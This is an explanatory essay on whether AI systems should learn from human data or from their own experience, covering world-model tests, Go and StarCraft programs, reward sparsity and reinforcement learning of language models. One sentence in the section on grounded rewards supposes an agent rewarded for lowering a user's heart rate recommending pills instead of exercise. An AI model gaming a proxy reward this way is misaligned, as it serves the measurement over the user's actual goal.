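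Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test. They reasoned that a system with a world model should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples, as a physicist relies on Newton's laws. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

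The researchers then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search found the correct law every time when applied to the predictions of a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

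In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found a more specific shortcut. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced often had the wrong pieces but exactly the right legal moves. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board. This is compatible with the earlier probes, which show that information about the board is present but not that the network will use it for new tasks.

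These experiments count against the idea that accurate prediction guarantees an understanding of causes, but they don't show that prediction can never lead to one. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa stresses that the team asked only whether models had developed such an understanding so far. A network trained only on coordinates also differs greatly from a language model, whose training text includes Newton's laws and many worked examples of them.

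*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to calculate distances and hence forces. In a simpler test, a network given ten times as many intervals needed about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

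Liu and colleagues first gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. Then they gave it only the planet's most recent positions instead of its long history. The network could no longer fit a whole curve, and it developed an internal representation of Newtonian force.

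This result fits poorly with a strict reading of the bitter lesson, because people chose all three changes. But none of them encodes the law of gravity. Like convolution in image recognition, they are general assumptions that make learning easier. The last one also has a drawback outside physics, since a language model that could see only the last few words would be useless for reading a contract.

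### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

It is hard to find a question that a full language model's training text doesn't cover. One solution is to train a model only on old text and ask it about later discoveries. Patel's essay setting out Sutton's case includes the prediction that a model trained on data from 1900 couldn't come up with relativity. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

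The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something close to this with Machina Mirabilis, a model that uses only text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, Hla described to the model physical observations of the time and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But most of its answers failed, often just imitating the style of old physics texts.

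We can't conclude much about prediction in general from this failure, because these models are weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them easy school science questions, most of which a random guess has a 25% chance of getting right.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (apparently Hla's model) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
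| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

A system that gets most easy science questions wrong is unlikely to discover relativity, however it was trained. Old text is also scarce. Luo and colleagues collected about 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, less than 1% of the amount used to train Olmo 3.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a test better suited to such models. The researchers showed talkie a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Even so,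 talkie had to go beyond its training text, which dates from before 1931 and contains no Python.

Such results depend on keeping later text out of the training data, which is difficult because archives add modern notes to old books and some documents carry the wrong date. When asked about 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. A model that appeared to rediscover relativity might simply have been trained on a later preface that described it.

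In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that even much stronger language models would fail Hassabis's test. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation that nobody has stated, sometimes from very few observations. Zahavy thinks Einstein must have relied on abduction, because he had little data that called for general relativity. Zahavy also thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

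The historical point is a good one, but one case can't establish what a whole class of systems will never do. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit study, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature. Sutton could also reply that he had already distinguished mathematics from the physical world.

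*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to historical text. These worlds would avoid leaks from later books, and researchers could create as many as they needed. If a system could find the laws of such worlds but made no comparable discoveries in real physics, that would suggest the remaining problems in physics are unusually hard.

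### What models fail to see

Today's strongest models also make mistakes that seem to fit Sutton's argument. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The Google researchers arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. They kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong.

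The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%.

Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. On the stricter measure, going from a little reasoning to a lot raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. If a model has misread a picture, thinking longer about it in words may not correct the mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

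One would expect this pattern from systems that learned mainly from writing, because people rarely write down where every object in a room is. Kelly and colleagues found another sign of dependence on text in 8% of the wrong answers, where the model either overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false statement in the question.

But the evidence for a basic limit is weak. Pictures appeared in 58% of the questions, so perception errors would have been common even if models did equally well on everything. Individual people got only 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on the whole set. The weakness is also shrinking quickly. On visual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the strict measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. And the exam tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, which is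 different from predicting what would happen if someone moved one of the mugs.

### Do children learn by imitation?

Patel defended imitation by pointing to children, who copy the sounds and actions of the people around them. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of how to do either. He said that psychologists recognize basic processes for prediction and for learning by trial and error, but no basic animal process of imitation. He added that squirrels learn about their world without schooling, and he believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

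Patel answered with the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures pass on skills. An Arctic seal hunter has to find the seals, prepare bait and process the meat safely. Nobody could work out all these steps alone, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small improvements. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples take days to prepare it. Someone who skipped steps might notice no harm for years, and so would wrongly conclude from trial and error that those steps were unnecessary.

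Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this kind of learning "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction. By this point, he and Patel disagreed more about what AI researchers should try to reproduce than about how children learn. Patel wants to explain how people came to build semiconductors and reach the moon, which no other animal can do, while Sutton cares more about what people have in common with animals.

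Developmental research gives each of them some support. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. But in a 2016 study, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks and found no evidence of such imitation. Sutton's description of early infancy may therefore be right.

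Older children do imitate, sometimes more than is useful. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box, adding some pointless actions. When the box was transparent, so that the pointless actions visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children kept copying them. This suggests that people have an unusually strong tendency to imitate, as Henrich's theory would predict, and that we would miss it by studying squirrels.

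Infants also learn from the order of the sounds they hear. In 1996 Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up speech without pauses. The infants then reacted differently to syllables that had regularly followed one another than to syllables that had done so only occasionally. Learning which syllables tend to follow which resembles what a language model learns in pretraining, and Sutton accepts this kind of learning from prediction as basic.

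Sutton's point about infants' movements still describes a real difference between children and language models. A child who tries to repeat a word hears the sound but never sees the motor commands that moved the speaker's tongue, so the child has to experiment and listen to the result. In pretraining, a language model gets the exact token it should have produced, so it can imitate without experimenting.

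## Does starting from human data help or hold a system back?

A system that starts by imitating people can go on to learn in other ways. Patel suggested to Sutton that developers use a language model as a prior (what a system already knows or tends to do before further learning) and then let it learn from experience. Sutton thought this was the wrong place to start, although he granted that nothing rules it out.

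### The lock-in claim

Sutton told Patel that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and moved on to scalable methods later. He saw no reason why that had to be bad, but said it "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He speculated that researchers become locked in to using what people know, and then lose to methods that scale.

This is a sociological claim about what researchers do once they have a method that works. A technical claim would be that starting from human data makes the system itself weaker than an identical system that started from nothing and had the same later training. The difference matters to a company deciding what to build. It can guard against researchers' bad habits, for example by paying a second team to work without human data, but better habits won't fix a technical harm.

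Sutton's "always" is a strong claim to base on a history he selected himself. Later in the interview, he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of research and said it need not hold for the next 70.

He also objected that a language model can't serve as a prior because it has no way to test what it has learned. But in the same answer he accepted that RL can use knowledge provided by people, because the reward can be used to check it. By this standard, a language model becomes a legitimate prior once a developer adds a reward, such as one for writing programs that pass their tests. It could still be a bad prior, and the best evidence on that comes from games.

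### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human players. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, one of AlphaGo's networks learned from 28 million positions in games from the internet. It was trained to predict the expert's next move, much as a language model predicts the next token, and learned to predict 57% of moves correctly.

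Copying human games alone did not produce a strong player. A network trained only on those games, and playing without looking ahead, won 11% of its games against an older program called Pachi. DeepMind therefore had its network play against itself for a day, in 10,000 batches of 128 games. Another network learned to estimate who would win, using 30 million positions from self-play. In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The search used the network trained only on human games to suggest moves, although the self-play version was stronger. One likely reason is that human players choose a wider variety of moves, which gave the search more good options.

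AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, October 2017) introduced a version that used no human games. It started with an untrained network, so its first moves were random.

The training method is described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and it spends more of them on moves that look promising. It then converts N(a), the number of simulations that began with move a, into a probability:

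π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (sum of N^(1/τ) over all moves)

The constant τ controls how much the program experiments. Suppose τ is 1 and the simulations try three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times. The moves then get probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining to push the network's probabilities toward these, and also teaches the network to predict the winner. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

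AlphaGo Zero also learns by a form of imitation, but it copies the results of its own search. Unlike a fixed record of human games, these examples get better as the program improves.

AlphaGo Zero beat two earlier versions of AlphaGo that had started from human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The Independent reported that after 40 days it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated the world's top player, Ke Jie.

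These scores prove that a Go program can do without human games, but they don't prove that human games do harm, because DeepMind had also changed other things. Silver and Hassabis write that AlphaGo Zero took only the stones on the board as input, while earlier versions also used some hand-designed descriptions of the board. It had one network instead of separate ones for choosing moves and predicting winners, and it no longer played out fast random games to evaluate positions.

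DeepMind also compared learning from human games with learning from self-play more directly. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the results.

| Measure | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Network trained on human games | Self-play network, after about 20 hours |
| Predicting who won an expert game | Network trained on human games | Self-play network, after about 15 hours |
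| Predicting the expert's next move | Network trained on human games | Network trained on human games |

The self-play network ended up about 500 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, a lead that predicts a score of about 95% in games between the two. Yet it was always worse at predicting what an expert would play. *Neural Networks for Chess* suggests that it had become superhuman, so it disagreed with the experts where it had found better moves. Once a system plays better than people, how well it predicts their moves is no longer a good measure of its skill.

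The result looks like a small version of the bitter lesson, since the network trained on human games led for most of a day and then fell behind for good. But that network was not trained through self-play, so the experiment compares imitation alone with experience alone, while Patel was asking about imitation followed by experience. AlphaGo Master is closer to that case, and it lost badly to AlphaGo Zero, although the two programs also differed in design. A clean test would give two identical programs the same self-play training and start only one of them from human games.

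The history of Go also counts against the sociological half of Sutton's argument, that researchers get locked into using human knowledge. DeepMind had a famous success with human games, but it dropped them within 19 months and built AlphaGo Zero itself, so researchers don't always get locked in.

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 of a newer type to train the networks on them, so most of the hardware was used to generate experience. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was very impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a positional advantage that took a long time to pay off. He attributed the improvement over AlphaGo to learning from experience without human knowledge.

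The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had learned from a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that he saw them as hybrids of learned behavior and human knowledge. People had supplied the rules and designed the search, for example. His objection to the phrase "blank slate" is fair, but it matters less for Sutton's argument, since the same search worked in three games and contained no advice on playing any of them well.

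### StarCraft with and without human replays

In 2019 DeepMind went back to human data for AlphaStar, a program that played StarCraft II. In this video game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a player takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost. DeepMind judged that a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

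Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why with an example in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Suppose a program has learned to fight fairly well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages building them. To learn that aircraft can be better than ground units, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of instructions that builds aircraft and uses them well.

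DeepMind used recordings of human games in three ways. The program first learned to predict what human players did. During RL, it was penalized for straying too far from that starting behavior. In some games, it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings. DeepMind then tested how much each of these helped, using a simplified setup with one map and one type of army.

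| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never does anything scores 0, and the easiest built-in opponent scores 418. Without human data, the program scored below that opponent. But the table gives only qualified support for starting from human data. RL after imitation added just 84 points, and most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human play throughout. DeepMind explains that ordinary RL concentrates on strategies that are easy to improve and abandons others that might have turned out better.

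The full version of AlphaStar also trained against a league of opponents, some used only to expose its weaknesses. In online games against people, it placed above 84% of ranked players after imitation alone and above 99.8% after 44 days of league training. The professional player Diego Schwimer said its strategies and style were "entirely its own", so its human start had not limited it to copying. But it did not dominate the best professionals the way AlphaGo Zero dominated Go. Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether the penalty for unusual play eventually held it back.

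The score of 149 comes from one method with limited training, so it doesn't prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, reached a professional level through self-play without human recordings, though its designers helped it by adding small rewards for useful steps such as earning gold. Even if StarCraft can be learned from scratch, AlphaStar is a counterexample to Sutton's "always". Silver had worked on AlphaGo Zero and knew how well a program could do without human games, but he and his colleagues still used human games for AlphaStar because they helped.

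### Getting the first reward

Programs could learn Go without human data, while human data helped a lot in StarCraft, partly because beginners get useful feedback more often in Go. When two programs place stones at random, one of them still wins, so even the first game gives them something to learn from. A StarCraft game between beginners may also have a winner, but winning clumsy games teaches a program little about long strategies that neither side has tried. A system that answers questions in words can get useful feedback much less often still.

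Suppose exactly one answer to a question earns a reward, and it is 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible answers of that length, or about 10⁹⁴. A system that guesses at random will find the right one about once in 10⁹⁴ tries, and until it does, every reward is zero and it learns nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took roughly 10²⁷ operations to train. Even if each guess took a single operation, that would be enough for only about one in 10⁶⁷ of those tries.

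Pretraining changes this by making the correct tokens more likely. The table shows how the chance of producing the whole answer depends on the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10⁹⁴ |
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 79% | 1 in 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

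A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. If one attempt in a batch of 100 is correct, the scoring method from the first section gives it +0.99 and each wrong attempt −0.01. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more successes.

Real questions usually have many acceptable answers, but that hardly helps a random guesser. If 10²⁰ answers were acceptable, finding one would still take about 10⁷⁴ tries. More frequent feedback helps far more, but whoever gives it has to know the answer already. If the system got a reward as soon as it produced each correct token, random guessing would need about 50,000 tries per token, or a million in total.

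The arithmetic shows that the system needs a good prior or more frequent feedback, but not that the prior must come from human text. The system could begin with easier problems and carry over what it learned, or start as a copy of an earlier system that had learned from experience. Sutton likes the last idea. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world again, while developers could teach one digital system and copy the result, and he expected this to save much more than learning from people would.

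Sutton also argues that reward is a small part of what an agent learns from. An agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions by watching what follows them, long before it achieves its goal. Infants learn a lot about objects this way without any reward. This is a good reply for a robot that can push things around, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to file a tax return, because random clicks rarely lead to anything resembling a finished form.

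OpenAI ran into this problem in an early project called Universe. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on it, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that they were trying to build an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but random typing and clicking earned rewards too rarely for it to learn. He now thinks the team "shouldn't have been working on that" so early. Developers have since returned to the same goal with agents built on language models.

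### From board games to language

The rules of Go define winning, so a program can judge its own games without human input. Language has no comparable standard for a good explanation or a kind letter, and more computing can't supply one. The conventions of English also exist only because people follow them, so two programs that communicated only with each other might invent an efficient language, but it wouldn't be English.

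Human text is therefore partly a prior and partly a description of the task. AlphaGo Zero's success is strong evidence about the prior, at least for tasks with a clear goal and an accurate simulator, but almost no evidence about whether a system can learn what people mean without learning from people. Sutton's preferred agents could learn English by talking to people, as children do. They would still depend on people but would learn from experience rather than from old text.

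Like language, StarCraft has a huge number of possible actions and a long delay before success, so AlphaStar is evidence for using human data to find a language model's first useful strategies. But StarCraft also has a clear winner and a fast simulator, and AlphaStar doesn't show what to use instead in tasks without them.

The game programs were also much narrower than language models. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, also learned Atari games, but DeepMind trained a separate version for each game. Citing Toby Ord, Patel asked whether this revealed a limit of RL. Sutton answered that MuZero's developers had never tried to make one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari are different situations.

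That defends the idea but gives no example of it. The leading general-purpose systems in December 2026 are still language models that began with human text. The impressive results from learning without human data come from particular games. Sutton expects this approach to win more generally, but that remains a forecast.

### Human data as a temporary fuel

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel concedes that researchers will probably find a method that starts from scratch and eventually beats every system that began with human data. But he denies that the first human-level system has to be built this way. AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games, so he concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful and just stops helping much with enough scale.

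He borrows Sutskever's comparison of data to fossil fuel. He argues that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants, so people needed a cheap fuel to get there, even though it would run out. In the same way, RL can now produce models that win mathematics medals or write whole applications, but only because it starts from a model that has learned from human text.

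Patel therefore mostly agrees with Sutton about which method wins in the long run, but disagrees about how to get there. The fuel comparison supports Sutton's view more than Patel acknowledges, though. Fossil fuels powered the economy that later built solar panels, but they also left behind the kind of lock-in Sutton means: power stations, pipelines and companies with strong reasons to keep using them.

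### The price of starting over

Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts that babies and animals don't learn by imitation but argues that Sutton overlooks how much computation it saves to imitate. Human text contains the results of billions of years of evolution and a long cultural history. Animals keep getting hit by cars because those that learn the danger can't easily warn the others, whereas a physicist can read about calculus instead of reinventing it. Trask estimates that relearning all of this from scratch could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²⁶ for a current AI model.

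The difference is a factor of 10²⁴. If training compute kept growing 4.3-fold a year, as it has since 2010, closing the gap would take about 38 years, but growth that fast would become unaffordable long before then.

But Trask's figure is an estimate of what evolution may have used, which can be far more than the task requires. No engineers guided evolution, and its main feedback was which organisms survived and reproduced. AlphaGo Zero took days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over thousands of years. Go is far simpler than the real world, so the same speedup may not be possible there, but the example shows that repeating a discovery can take less effort than making it the first time.

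Sutton wants researchers to design the learning method, which would replace part of what evolution did, so he isn't proposing to rerun evolution either. His idea of copying trained systems also answers the example of the cars, since only one agent would have to learn about traffic. Trask's argument is strongest against a version of Sutton's view in which every agent must rediscover everything alone. It also leaves Sutton with the question of how much must be built into a new agent before it can learn anything useful from experience.

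### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

Karpathy's (2025) reply to Sutton, *Animals vs Ghosts*, centers on that question. He accepts much of Sutton's criticism, including that humans influence every stage of training. He also agrees that nobody has a single, clean algorithm that a developer could release into the world to learn from experience alone, and he isn't sure one exists.

People usually offer two examples to show that a system can learn without starting from human data. The first is AlphaZero, which Karpathy dismisses because Go is so simple and closed that he considers it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". The second is animals, such as Sutton's squirrel. Karpathy responds with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system would. Evolution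 must have prepared its brain in advance, and Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is really a brain maturing.

AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they have a huge supply of documents. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", an imperfect way to give a network's billions of parameters a useful starting point before RL. He calls the result a ghost rather than an animal, because it is an imperfect copy of the people whose writing it learned from. He considers such systems "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with earlier AI, although they fall short of the ideal. In *The space of minds*, he adds that animal intelligence, shaped by survival, reproduction and social life, is only one point in a large space of possible minds.

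In their interview, Patel found a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. The human genome is so small that evolution seems to pass on mainly a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy answered that pretraining also develops general procedures, such as learning a new task from examples in the prompt, and that only these procedures resemble what evolution provides.

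He then moved closer to Sutton's view by conceding that the stored knowledge is probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This reliance on stored knowledge would be a technical kind of lock-in that could affect even researchers with no attachment to human data.

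Starting from human data can limit exploration, because a prior raises the chance of some answers by lowering the chance of others. If a pretrained model gives the best answer a probability of one in a billion because people never write anything like it, the model will almost never try it, and RL can't reward an answer that never appears. This is a reason to make the system explore beyond what people usually do, rather than to start from nothing, since a random guesser would be even less likely to find a long answer. AlphaGo started from human games but used search to explore beyond them, and it played novel moves against Lee Sedol.

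## Can reinforcement learning take language models beyond human data?

Developers now hope to do with language models what DeepMind did with AlphaGo: start from human data, then surpass it through RL. Silver and Sutton made the general case for learning this way in an April 2025 paper. They are less critical of language models there than Sutton is in interviews, writing that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation.

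### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can make a system competent in many fields, but they think imitation alone probably can't make it superhuman. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. They also expect any fixed method of producing synthetic data to fall behind as models improve. An agent's own experience improves with the agent. In self-play, for example, a stronger Go program automatically faces a stronger opponent.

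The agents they propose would differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways.

| | Chatbot trained on human data | Proposed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of experience | Short conversations, with little carried over | One stream that continues for months or years |
| Actions and observations | Mostly exchanges text with a user | Also operates computers, sensors and laboratory equipment |
| Rewards | People's opinions of its answers | Measured effects of its actions |
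| Reasoning | Imitates human trains of thought | Plans by predicting what its actions will cause, perhaps in a non-human form |

The change in rewards matters most for getting beyond human data. In RL from human feedback, someone reads an answer and decides whether it is good, without seeing what happens when anyone acts on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe just by reading it. If someone eats the cake and says whether it tasted good, the reward is grounded, because it measures a consequence of the recipe. Both rewards come from people, but an agent that learns only from the expert will never discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes.

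Someone still has to choose what to measure. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend pills instead of exercise. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines several measurements to suit the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. Most of the data would then come from the agent's experience, with a small amount of feedback from people about what they want.

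### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

As early signs of this change, Silver and Sutton cite two systems that learned mathematics through RL. One comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a text predictor with 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They left out example answers because they suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried.

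Each training step followed the RL method described in the first section. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, giving its reasoning before each final answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and nothing judged the reasoning itself. The scores differed slightly from those in the earlier example, because the team also divided by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards:

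A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

where r is the reward for one attempt.

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and four attempts are correct. The correct ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the model. To keep training stable, the team limited how much a single update could gain by changing a token's probability, and penalized the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. They replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point in small stages.

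Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, the average score on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer because it had started to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had shown it examples of either during RL.

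R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The team therefore added example answers, preference data and more RL to the training of the finished model, R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
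| Programming contests, share of human competitors beaten | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| How often a judge prefers its answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1 was far more pleasant to use than R1-Zero and better at programming, but on the mathematics and science tests it gained little or got worse. This fits the team's suspicion about human examples but supports it only weakly, because the two models also differed in their RL training. R1's included a reward for sticking to one language.

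R1-Zero still relied on human data. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many worked solutions. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure let the model produce plausible attempts, and RL then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

### AlphaProof

The other system, DeepMind's AlphaProof, was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2024. It wrote its proofs in a formal language, so a computer could check every step. R1-Zero's checker needed the right answer in advance, whereas a proof checker needs only a precise statement of the problem, so a system can train on problems nobody has solved.

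According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof first saw about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more, or about 1,000 for every human proof. This ratio shows how well a checker turns compute into data, but not how many of those proofs contained a new idea. People also supplied many of the problems. According to DeepMind's 2024 announcement, a language model translated problems from ordinary mathematical writing into the formal language.

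### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

A model that solves more problems after RL may have learned something new, or it may have become more consistent at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate this reliably, researchers make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

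pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 0.20. Its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds, and pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, for example if it improves the model on an easy problem but leads it to abandon an unusual approach that a harder problem needs.

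| | Success rate, easier problem | Success rate, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition math problems and tested it on 821 others.

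| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL, the model was nearly three times as likely as before to solve a new problem on the first try, but with 256 tries per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems. The researchers saw the same reversal in programming and visual mathematics, and in models that other teams had trained. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, one model could solve 23 before RL and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23.

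Lucky guesses could distort such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The model without RL had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. It is close to impossible for a program to pass a full set of tests by luck, so lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results.

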